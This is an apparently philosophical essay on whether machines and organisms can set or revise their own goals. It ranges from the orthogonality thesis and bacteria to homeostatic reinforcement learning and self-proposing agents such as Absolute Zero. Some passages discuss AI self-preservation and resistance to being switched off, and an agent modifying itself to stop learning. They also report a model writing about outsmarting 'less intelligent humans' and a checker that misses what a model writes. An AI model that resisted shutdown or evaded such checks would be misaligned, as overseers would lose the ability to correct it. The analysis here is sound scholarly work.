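In 2021, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a related criticism of the argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. A forum post by one of them, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, gives the argument's two premises: artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think the first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips.

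Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who warn about AI readily suppose that the machine might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. They ask why it would not also occur to the machine that killing humans is bad, or that its goal deserves some reflection.

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider the thought that killing humans is bad, but intelligence also involves rejecting false thoughts. If "bad" means that the machine will win fewer games, then killing humans is not bad, all else being equal. If "bad" means contrary to the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing is bad and still not care.

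The first part of this answer misses the point, because people who call killing bad don't mean that it results in lost games of Go. The second part is better, and it relies on the same gap between understanding and wanting that causes trouble for Totschnig. According to Häggström, the gap would close only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true but does not rule it out. Someone could accept the first two conditions and still expect the machine to go on making paperclips.

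The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that the goal of a machine that did so would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. With enough ingenuity, anyone can redescribe any change of goal in this way. Häggström concedes that his reply is a little circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he is defending.

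### Good enough, finished and layered goals

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's article, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) rejects the claim that a rational agent never does anything that changes its goal, because the claim assumes a perfect reasoner. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself, so every real machine will sometimes be wrong about the effects of its actions. It might change its goal by mistake, through an action that it expected to leave the goal unchanged.

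That is true, but such a change would be an accident. Petersen points out that if a hammer blow rearranged his brain and improved his thinking, we would not say he had learned anything. Likewise, a machine that damages its own goal has not revised it for a reason.

A machine could also change its goal deliberately. Dennis notes that a machine with limited time may do better to take the first option that is good enough than to look for the best. Suppose the paperclip machine accepts any plan that should yield at least 4 paperclips. If switching its goal to stamps should yield 5 paperclips, and the machine happens to consider that plan first, it will switch. It foresees the change, which is acceptable under its paperclip goal but not preferred. The argument for goal preservation therefore doesn't hold for every agent that settles for good enough, as real agents often must. A designer could,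 however, set a much higher threshold for plans that would change the goal.

Goals also need not be open-ended. Dennis explains that in AI planning, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the machine either has or has not brought about, such as having enough paperclips. A machine that reaches such a goal can drop it and take up another. Bostrom points out that a machine may not stop even if its goal is limited. If it maximises expected utility and its goal is to make 32 paperclips, it could go on checking for ever that it had really made 32, because each check would make it slightly more certain and no other action would raise its expected utility more. So the machine must also be able to treat a goal as finished. It then needs another one, and Dennis says that researchers have ways for a system to select among goals but no widely accepted way for it to add new ones.

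Dennis also describes a machine with goals in layers. The top goal might be to serve humanity, and a lower one to make paperclips. When the machine judges that people have enough paperclips, it replaces the lower goal with making something more useful. Because the top goal never changes, she expects Totschnig to deny that such a machine is fully autonomous. She is less sure. A machine that took up and dropped projects for the good of humanity would seem autonomous to most people. If nothing could make a doctor stop caring about her patients, we wouldn't usually think she lacked autonomy. "Serve humanity" is also at least as vague as "health", so the machine would still have to work out what its goal involved.

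Some of the programs that Dennis describes represent values as constraints. One, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, can veto a choice of target that would break the laws of war. If we read step 4 as covering every standard, this constraint is a counterexample, because the governor rules options out without aiming at anything. But Dennis says that computational values generally limit how a system pursues its goals and don't lead it to adopt new ones, although she sees no reason in principle why they couldn't.

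### Machines that are unsure of their goals

Stuart Russell, whose idea of learning what people value from their choices came up in connection with careers, wants machines to be uncertain of their objective. Petersen describes how designs of this general kind work. The machine considers many possible utility functions $U_i$ and gives each a probability $p_i$ of being the right one. It then scores each outcome $w$ by the weighted average:

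$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i p_i\, U_i(w)$$

Suppose a machine is 70 per cent confident that people want as many paperclips as possible, and 30 per cent confident that they want a moderate number and would hate to lose their paper. Turning all the paper into paperclips scores 10 on the first view and −50 on the second, which averages −8. Making a moderate number scores 6 and 8, which averages 6.6, so the machine makes a moderate number. If it became 95 per cent confident of the first view, the averages would be 7 and 6.1, and it would turn all the paper into paperclips.

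The machine's plans change as it learns about people, but it keeps what Petersen calls a value criterion, such as doing what people would find most rewarding. He quotes Bostrom's remark that learning changes "only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose goal is to realise the values that someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changed the utility function itself, a realistic agent would have an incentive to turn itself into one that did not learn. An agent with a fixed but unknown goal has no such incentive, because learning more helps it reach the goal.

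This design still needs somebody to supply a goal, but the goal is vague enough to leave the machine something to learn. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp difference between learning about a vague final goal and acquiring a new one. We can say that Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, stops valuing money for its own sake and comes to value good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and finds out how. Petersen also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent persuades itself that it wants whatever is easy to get. The scoring rule that rewarded the young doctor for no longer wanting a discovery had the same fault.

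In a proposal for "free agents" that members of the online forum LessWrong have debated, the designer chooses how the agent initially evaluates states of the world, but this criterion isn't fixed. The agent revises it from time to time by reasoning, using principles it has learned from dealing with its environment.

One critic objected that the initial evaluation matters enormously unless nearly all starting points lead to the same conclusion. The proposer expects some convergence but does not know how much, and suggests giving agents different initial evaluations, placing them in different environments and comparing the results. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström describes three possibilities. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could end up with almost any final goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, it could end up with only one. There might also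 be a few possible final goals, and the machine's starting point would determine which one it reached.

The experiment could show how much the starting point matters, but convergence among the agents would not show that their values were right, since people all over the world have also converged on wearing jeans. An agent can correct its beliefs when its predictions fail, but the proposal offers no equivalent of observation for correcting its values, unless the agent already has a standard for telling better evaluations from worse ones. That standard would come from its designer or its training, much as people's first standards come from their genes and upbringing. An agent that started out valuing only paperclips might use its principles to question that goal, or it might just become better at defending it.

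## Whether ends can come from staying alive: a bacterium

A bacterium has neither a designer nor an upbringing, but some biologists and philosophers think it has ends of its own. In their view, it has these ends because it must keep itself alive, and no existing machine gets its goals that way.

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by spinning the long filaments on its surface. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the sugar concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it swims for longer stretches towards the sugar than away from it and gradually moves to where there is more.

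Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call this kind of behaviour an "evolved automatism" in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. The bacterium doesn't intend anything, and there may be no food at the top of the gradient. But they hold that it acts on its own behalf and for its own reasons, and that no algorithm does.

### Things that make themselves

An active bacterium has to keep working to remain a bacterium, whereas a bicycle can sit in a shed for a month and still be a bicycle. The bacterium's proteins wear out and its membrane needs repair. Its enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. All this takes energy from food, and if the bacterium goes without food for long enough, it falls apart. So sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it without an engineer having to decide this.

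Kant described living things in similar terms in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. One cog in a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and the watch can't replace a missing cog. Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, but that this doesn't prove nature contains any. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, call organisms "Kantian wholes" and drop his reservation.

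In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". They called living systems purposeless and said that purposes belong to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, but the original theory shows that someone can accept its whole account of how a cell rebuilds itself and still deny that the cell has ends.

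In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde add the missing part by arguing that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by some norm. A bacterium makes its own boundary and spends its own energy on swimming, whereas a speck of dust only drifts with the current. The bacterium can also go wrong, by swimming into poison. The three define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adapts its dealings with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself, and they say explicitly that the definition is not restricted to living organisms. A candle flame helps to sustain itself by drawing in air and melting wax, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it doesn't adapt when the wax runs low.

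### Whether it ought to persist

Jaeger and colleagues derive a minimal standard of conduct from self-production: "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". But the fact that a bacterium would die without sugar shows only that it needs sugar, not that it ought to survive. A candle flame needs wax, and nobody thinks it ought to go on burning. Jaeger and colleagues exclude flames and hurricanes because these don't make their own parts. That is a real difference in how they keep going, but it is hard to see why making its own parts would mean that a bacterium ought to survive.

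The claim that sugar is good for the bacterium is easier to defend. A doctor can know what is good for the anthrax bacterium without thinking that anyone should supply it. If "good" is used only in this sense, the argument succeeds, because the bacterium can do well or badly by a standard that nobody set.

However, the bacterium does not use survival as a standard to decide where to swim. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest, because they fit the same receptors as a sugar it can digest. The cell responds to how often molecules bind to its receptors. Only we compare the result with survival and call the trip a waste. Still, the bacterium's mistake harms the bacterium itself, whereas a thermostat misled by a nearby hot lamp leaves its owner cold. This difference is a reason to say that the end belongs to the bacterium, even if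 nothing inside it represents that end.

It does not follow that the bacterium sets its own ends, though these writers often say it does. It never chose to stay alive, so survival is causally given. Survival is also fixed, and so is the cell's way of pursuing it, since Jaeger and colleagues accept that a bacterium can acquire new expectations about the world only through natural selection, over generations. The people Schmidtz describes can at least reject survival if they find a reason to, but a bacterium has no reasons to weigh, and so none that could support its survival or count against it. Its end comes from its own organisation, as the argument claims, but it can no more change that end than Simon's factory procedure could change its costs.

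### Natural selection as an engineer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that organisms have a kind of purpose that machines lack. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She builds a robot to look after her capsule while she hibernates for four hundred years. The robot has to find power, avoid danger and deal with other robots, so it will need goals that she can't foresee, but all of them derive from her wish to survive. Dennett borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are only derived, he argues, then ours are too, because natural selection gave us our purposes much as she gave the robot its own.

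Dennett held that an agent has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, which he called taking the intentional stance. So he didn't conclude that our purposes are unreal. Jaeger and colleagues object that his account only treats organisms *as if* they were agents. Dennett would reply that it leaves nothing out, because there is no further fact about agency.

His comparison has an obvious gap, because a robot can get its purpose from its engineer or owner, but natural selection has no purposes that an organism could get in the same way. Dennett answered that selection can favour a design for a good reason even though nobody thought of that reason. For example, a sugar receptor spreads because it helps cells feed.

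The two views disagree about bacteria that kill themselves when a virus infects them, before it can multiply. This protects the cells around them. Those neighbours are often close relatives, so selection can favour the trait, and on Dennett's view the mechanism is doing what it is for. By the standard of staying alive, the cell has made a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues include reproduction in their account of self-manufacture, so they could say that the cell acts for its lineage. But then the end is no longer the cell's own survival, and their view moves closer to Dennett's.

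A bacterium assembled by chance a minute ago, identical to other bacteria in every detail, would have no ancestors, so selection would have given it no purposes. It would still starve without sugar. The self-maintenance view seems better here. What is good for a cell appears to depend on how it works now, though what some of its mechanisms are for depends on past selection.

### Uses that nobody can list

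Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman make a stronger claim, which would mean that no machine running an algorithm can have goals of its own. One of their examples is an engine block, which is made to drive a car. People can also use it as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, keep wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody could list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. For example, we can't infer that the block can crack coconuts from knowing that it can hold down paper.

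Roli and colleagues argue that a program can work only with its ontology, the catalogue of objects, properties and rules that its programmers gave it. It can work out that the block opens coconuts if its programmers specified that the block has sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that sharp corners break breakable things, but then the use was already implicit in the program. Organisms find uses that were not in any catalogue. Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can do everything that organisms do, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible if it runs on algorithms.

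Roli and colleagues also say that algorithms can't find new uses for things because they can't want anything. A thing is useful only for some purpose, so an agent without purposes has nothing to look for. But the claim that algorithms can't want anything comes from the account of self-maintenance, not from the engine block example, so anyone who doubts that account can also doubt the claim.

Much of the remaining argument depends on the word "implicit". A program with a good simulation of physics could drop a virtual coconut on a virtual engine block and find that the coconut breaks, even if nobody had given it a rule about coconuts. Roli and colleagues would have to say that this discovery was implicit in the program. But in that sense, everything a bacterium does may be implicit in its chemistry. Jaeger and colleagues deny this because they think physical laws make living organisation possible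 without determining it. That is a large claim about physics, and the many uses of an engine block don't support it.

Both papers compare their reasoning with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved, roughly, that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But a stronger system can prove the statements that a weaker one misses. Roli and colleagues accept that we can always extend a model to include a behaviour it left out. So even if every program misses some behaviour, each behaviour may still be captured by some program. A person or a crow discovers only finitely many uses for things in a lifetime, and some program could reproduce them all. Roli and colleagues could answer that such a program would only be copying discoveries an organism had already made. That may be true, but the lack of a complete list doesn't establish this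 claim about how organisms make discoveries.

Roli and colleagues also appeal to Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who drew an abstract diagram of a system that produces its own parts and argued that no model could capture such a system completely. Mossio and colleagues showed in 2009 that a computer program can model the diagram. Roli and colleagues reply that Rosen never ruled out models of some, or even most, of what living things do.

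Jaeger and colleagues think robots with bodies do no better. A robot might bump into the engine block and learn that it is hard and sharp, but it could not know that this brings it closer to an open coconut, while pushing the block to the left does not. If the task takes several such steps, the robot can succeed only by blind luck. Yet bacteria also gained their ability to climb gradients by blind luck, since they got it, as Jaeger and colleagues say, through trial and error over countless generations.

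In *Emergence of Organisms* two years earlier, Roli and Kauffman (2020) had themselves described a robot that benefits from an accident. The robot sweeps a floor that has bumps near the charging sockets. It hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it now reaches the sockets faster. If such robots could pass on their dents, the dent would spread. Like a bacterium with a lucky mutation, the robot doesn't recognise its good fortune.

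Jaeger and colleagues add a regress that resembles Simon's. They argue that an algorithm must determine which features of a situation are relevant before it can solve a problem. Determining that is another problem, with relevant features of its own, and so on without end. They conclude that something other than an algorithm must determine what is relevant. But a bacterium inherits receptors for certain chemicals and ignores most others, so it doesn't have to work out what is relevant. A program can also start from built-in settings, which stop the regress in the same way.

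Roli and colleagues argue that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its internal organisation. In an informal LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter answered that a language model has plenty of such history in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is a fair reply if "history" means memory, but it doesn't address the point about self-maintenance, because the weights do nothing to repair the computer that runs them.

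*Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* (2023) criticizes a related paper by Kauffman and Roli for treating information as meaningful from the start. This may conflict with the theory of autopoiesis, since Maturana and Varela warned against confusing an observer's terms with the processes being described. The same warning applies to the claim that a bacterium "evaluates" sugar.

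In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reviews a different argument, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, and finds it shows only that machines with general intelligence are impossible in practice with current mathematics. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion, applying it only to the present algorithmic approach. They think it might not apply to robots made from living cells. They take seriously the objection that nobody could tell a true agent from a good imitation by its behaviour, and reply that their account explains more, including how organisms repair themselves.

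### Robots with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that engineers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that put self-preservation above their other goals. Living things keep conditions such as temperature within safe limits, a process called homeostasis, and Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well it is going. They suggest that a robot with a similar process might acquire a motive of its own and something equivalent to feelings.

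In this plan, soft materials could give a robot a body that is easy to hurt. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that the robot would also have to sense its own internal state to notice threats and act to reduce them. Vulnerability alone would not be enough, since a wine glass is vulnerable and has no goals. An engineer would have to make the robot respond to damage as something to avoid. Even then, the robot would protect its body but not build it, so it would not meet Roli and colleagues' requirements, although it might meet the looser definition in *Defining Agency*.

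Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already worked out the mathematics for a simulated animal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the programmer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin calculate the reward from the state of the animal's body. In the simplest case, the body has one level $h$, such as blood sugar, and a set point $h^*$. The animal's drive is its distance from the set point, and its reward is the fall in that distance:

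$$D(h) = |h^* - h|, \qquad r = D(h_{\text{before}}) - D(h_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal raises the level by 3. An animal that eats at level 6 goes from a distance of 4 to a distance of 1, so it gets a reward of $4 - 1 = 3$. If it eats at level 9, it overshoots to 12 and gets a reward of $1 - 2 = -1$. Whether the same food is worth eating or avoiding therefore depends on the animal's current level.

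In this version, however, a starving animal gets no more from a meal than a slightly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the drive grow faster than the distance. Squaring the distance is one way to do this:

| Level before and after the meal | Reward, plain distance | Reward, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 64 − 25 = 39 |
| 6 to 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 16 − 1 = 15 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

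They also prove that an animal that discounts the future and maximizes its reward will keep its body as close as possible to the set point over time, with later deviations counting for less. This result depends on discounting. If reward is simply the reduction in distance from the set point, an animal that goes from 6 to 9 to 10 gets $3 + 1 = 4$. One that drops to 2 before recovering to 10 gets $-4 + 8 = 4$, so without discounting, nearly starving doesn't reduce its total reward. If each later step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, the safer route gets 3.9 and the other gets 3.2.

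The model also explains how animals prepare for a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol that lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals also learned to warm up at the cue, because this kept their temperature closer to the set point. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends the approach to feeding over long periods.

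So an agent of this kind can acquire instrumental ends that nobody programmed, such as warming up at a cue, and it can value the same meal differently as its needs change. But it can't revise its set point. If the programmer changed the set point from 10 to 20, eating at level 10 would give a reward of $10 - 7 = 3$ instead of $-3$, and the agent would learn to keep eating. Nothing happens to the agent when its level reaches zero unless the programmer adds a rule for that, whereas a bacterium's need for sugar doesn't depend on any such rule.

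Keramati and Gutkin simply call the set point the ideal internal state. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, they supported this by referring to active inference, the theory that organisms act to avoid surprising states. They suggest the drive can be read as surprise, $D = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of finding an organism in a given state. A state with probability 0.9 then has a drive of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a drive of about 4.6. But a state can be common and still be bad, as untreated high blood pressure is for many people. Natural selection may explain why most set points are healthy, since animals with disastrous ones left fewer descendants. Even so, the value of those set points depends on whether survival is worth having.

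### Beds, oaks and language models

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle to distinguish machines from living things. An oak grows and feeds itself because of what it is. A wooden bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that, and if it burns, it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes AI systems with beds because people impose ends on these systems through design, training and deployment, even if the systems have complicated internal dynamics or modify themselves.

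Fourie argues that imposed ends can create further ends. Aristotle observed that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, and he called this hypothetical necessity. Similarly, if designers reward a system for planning far ahead and then put it somewhere with few resources, it may have to gather resources to succeed. Fourie thinks we should expect such instrumental goals, including self-preservation, and manage them, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans. He doubts that anyone can remove them the way one removes a bug.

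The bacterium swims towards sugar in order to survive, whereas the paperclip maximiser would try to survive so that it could make paperclips. A machine's resistance to being switched off therefore does not by itself show that staying in existence is one of its final goals.

*Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, arguing that they lack the self-producing organisation of living things because people define their objectives, training procedures and constraints. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, contrasts organisms, which set intrinsic goals, with algorithms, which need an outside agent to supply a target. These descriptions fit how engineers build present systems, but they show only that the systems' goals have an outside cause, not that the goals are fixed.

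Having a designer doesn't rule out self-maintenance either. In 2010 Craig Venter's team chemically synthesized a bacterial genome and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. That genome was largely a copy of a natural one, but suppose engineers one day design a cell from scratch to produce insulin. Producing insulin would be an end they had imposed, like the bed's. But the cell would also have to rebuild itself and would die without food, so whatever makes sugar good for *E. coli* would make it good for this cell too. Like *E. coli*, it would not have chosen to keep itself alive and could not decide to stop trying.

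## Agents that choose their own training goals

Some programs already set their own goals, mostly for practice. They use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Keramati and Gutkin used for their simulated animals. Over many attempts, a program adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward.

Usually an engineer picks the task and writes the reward for it. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) review programs that do part of this work themselves. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learning signals. They have in mind children's play, in which a child may decide on her own to build a tower, judge for herself when it is finished, and learn to stack blocks in the process.

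A goal in their sense has two parts, a description $z_g$ and a function $R_g$ that scores how well the agent has done. Take a robot arm with a cube on a table. The description could be a spot on the table, and the function could give 1 if the cube ends up close enough to that spot and 0 otherwise:

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

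Here $\varphi(s)$ is the position of the cube in situation $s$, $D$ is the distance between two positions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error that still counts as success. The goal space is the set of goals the agent can represent and choose from. For this arm, it might be every position on the table.

### The loop

An autotelic agent repeats these steps:

1. It observes its situation and picks a goal from the goal space, such as a spot on the left of the table.
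2. It tries to reach the goal, using a policy that takes account of both the situation and the goal, and stores what happened. Suppose the cube slides too far and stops at the back edge.
3. It goes over its stored attempts and relabels some failures as successes at other goals. The push failed to put the cube on the left, but it would have been a perfect way to put the cube at the back edge.
4. It scores each attempt with its internal reward, the function $R_g$ for whichever goal the attempt now carries.
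5. It updates its policy, so that it becomes more likely to do what worked for each goal.
6. It may also update its goal space, its reward function and the rule by which it picks goals.

Relabelling uses a failed push to teach the arm how to reach a different spot. The arm can still pick the left side of the table as its goal, and may do so on the next round. This makes relabelling different from the scoring rule that gave the young doctor points for no longer wanting a discovery, though the two may look alike.

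Colas and colleagues list four things an agent could learn: how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid goals, which goal to pick, and how to score the result. They call an agent autotelic if it picks its own goals, even if it learns none of the other three. Few agents learn all four, and in most of the systems reviewed, engineers had defined the goals and rewards beforehand.

Colas and colleagues' definition of an autotelic agent is easy to meet, as their example of Agent57 shows. Agent57 is a program that plays video games. Before each round of training, it selects how much weight to give to exploring and how much to the game score. Its makers did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we treat the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. Counting the mechanism this way changes nothing in the program, so we can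 learn little from the label about whether the goals are the agent's own. To judge that, we have to look at how the agent picks them.

### Learning progress

An agent that picks goals at random wastes much of its time, because some goals are trivial and others are impossible. It can instead prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, which it reaches on some attempts and misses on others. But if one of the goals is to call a coin toss correctly, the agent will succeed half the time however long it practises, so under this rule it will keep choosing that goal.

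A rule based on learning progress avoids the problem by looking at how much the agent's success rate has changed lately. Suppose that its success rates on goals A, B and C have changed by 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The designer makes 30 per cent of the choices random and lets the rest follow progress. Each goal gets a chance of 0.10 from the random choices, and the three changes add up to 0.25, so the chances are:

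$$P(A) = 0.10 + 0.7 \times \frac{0.20}{0.25} = 0.66$$

$$P(B) = 0.10 + 0.7 \times \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.24$$

$$P(C) = 0.10 + 0.7 \times \frac{0}{0.25} = 0.10$$

The random choices are useful because C may be too hard now but become learnable once the agent has mastered A. When the agent has mastered A, its success rate on A stops changing, so it shifts its practice to other goals. Many systems count a fall in success as much as a rise, so an agent that starts to forget A will go back to it.

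Nobody tells the agent to practise A, but people chose the rule that favours progress, and another rule would have led the same agent to practise a different goal. Colas and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the failure rate by progress, so that the agent prefers goals at which it is still bad. If it succeeds at A 90 per cent of the time and at B 20 per cent, A now counts for $0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$ and B for $0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04$. With the same share of random choices, the agent picks B 57 per cent of the time and A 33 per cent.

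An agent can use learning progress to select its goals without having learning progress as a further end, contrary to step 4 of the argument. In the simple version, the arm gets a reward when the cube lands where it should, but none for improving. The selection rule settles what the arm practises, much as a coin toss settles a choice between two hobbies. Step 4 fits better if the designer also rewards the goal-picking part of the agent for finding useful goals.

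### Early systems and their successors

In 2019 Colas and others built CURIOUS, an agent that controlled a simulated robot arm. Its four kinds of achievable goal were reaching a point, pushing a cube, lifting a cube and stacking one cube on another. It chose what to practise by measuring its average progress on each kind. The designers also added impossible goals, involving cubes beyond the arm's reach, and the agent learned to spend little time on them. It learned skills in an order that nobody had specified. But it could not have chosen another kind of goal, such as making a loud noise with a cube, because its designers had fixed the kinds of goal and the distances that counted as success.

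IMAGINE, from 2020, went further because its goals were sentences. According to Colas and colleagues, it learned to score itself from descriptions of what it had done while exploring, and it made new goals by recombining sentences it had already encountered. An agent that knows "grow a blue plant" and "grasp a red chair" can set itself the goal "grasp a blue plant", even if nobody has ever used that sentence. They report that inventing goals helped the agent explore more widely and handle unfamiliar goals better. The words came from outside the agent, and programmers wrote the method of recombining them. That alone does not distinguish it from a child, who also learns most of the words for what she wants from other people.

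More recent systems often build on language models. *HERAKLES* (2025) presents an agent for Crafter, a simplified survival game, that learns a high-level policy to direct the work and, at the same time, a low-level policy to carry it out. If the low-level skills stayed the same, the agent would struggle as its goals became more complex. People supplied the game and the training method, and the agent changed both policies.

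*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that when researchers ask language models to invent training problems, they usually filter or score them using an explicit measure of how interesting they are, a reward, or a program that checks the answers. Even language agents that write their own tasks have limits in their code, and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes the aim as building agents that only appear to choose their own goals.

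### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on coding problems that it wrote for itself. The same model had two roles, proposing problems and solving them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so that the input [1, 2] gives the output 6. The model practised three kinds of problem:

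- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [3] is as good an answer as [1, 2].
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short message about them, write the program.

For the first two kinds, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output. For the third, the model takes a program from its collection and proposes new inputs and the message. A proposed program must run without errors, avoid forbidden modules and give the same output when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers, so marking them doesn't require a person or another model whose mistakes the solver could learn to exploit.

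The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, Zhao and colleagues have the model try each problem eight times and calculate the share of attempts that succeed, $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts therefore earns $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. Other results earn the following:

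| Solved out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for proposing it | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues explain that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most, but in the formula the highest reward goes to a problem solved only once. The two can be reconciled, because very hard problems are risky to propose. If the model really has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all eight times with probability $(1-p)^8$ and then earns nothing for proposing it. Its average reward is

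$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

This is highest, at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. It falls to 0.53 when $p$ is 1/8 and to 0.50 when $p$ is 1/2. So over many proposals, the rule favours problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written problems in coding and mathematics. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable earlier model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. The new model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code. Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 13.2 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

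The "zero" in the title refers to the absence of training problems and answers collected by people, but Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Zhao and colleagues also gave it one starting program, which returns its input, though they think the model could have managed without it. They wrote the proposer's instructions, which call for creative problems that need "deep algorithmic reasoning" and differ from the earlier examples it is shown. They describe the goals as "entirely self-generated by the learner", which is true of the individual problems but not of the kinds of problem or the criteria for a good one.

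Zhao and colleagues tested how much it mattered that the model learned to choose its problems well, using the 7-billion-parameter version not specialised in code. The full method raised its average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the model still proposed problems but was not trained as a proposer, it reached 45.4, gaining 5.6 of the 7.0 points without the reward for good proposals. Leaving the earlier examples out of the instructions lowered the average more, to 43.8. These comparisons cover only one model, but they suggest that learning to choose problems added little to a set-up that people had already designed well.

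Humans also chose the reward formula. Zhao and colleagues tried extra rewards for complicated programs and for variety, saw no significant difference, and settled on the simpler formula. The model's proposals became more complex and more varied during training without any reward for either.

While devising a problem, a version of the system based on the model Llama wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". This worried Zhao and colleagues, who call it an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. It is weak evidence of a new final goal, since the instructions had asked for a kind of IQ test that would be hard for a "test subject", and the sentence may just be an exaggeration of that request. Still, it shows that a checker that examines only programs and answers will miss much of what a model writes before producing them.

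### What people supplied and what the agents changed

| | CURIOUS | IMAGINE | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Given: kinds of goal and possible target positions | Partly given: sentences it had met, and a method of recombining them | Given: three kinds of problem about Python programs |
| Reward | Given: closeness to the target | Learned from descriptions | Given: a formula for proposing and one for solving |
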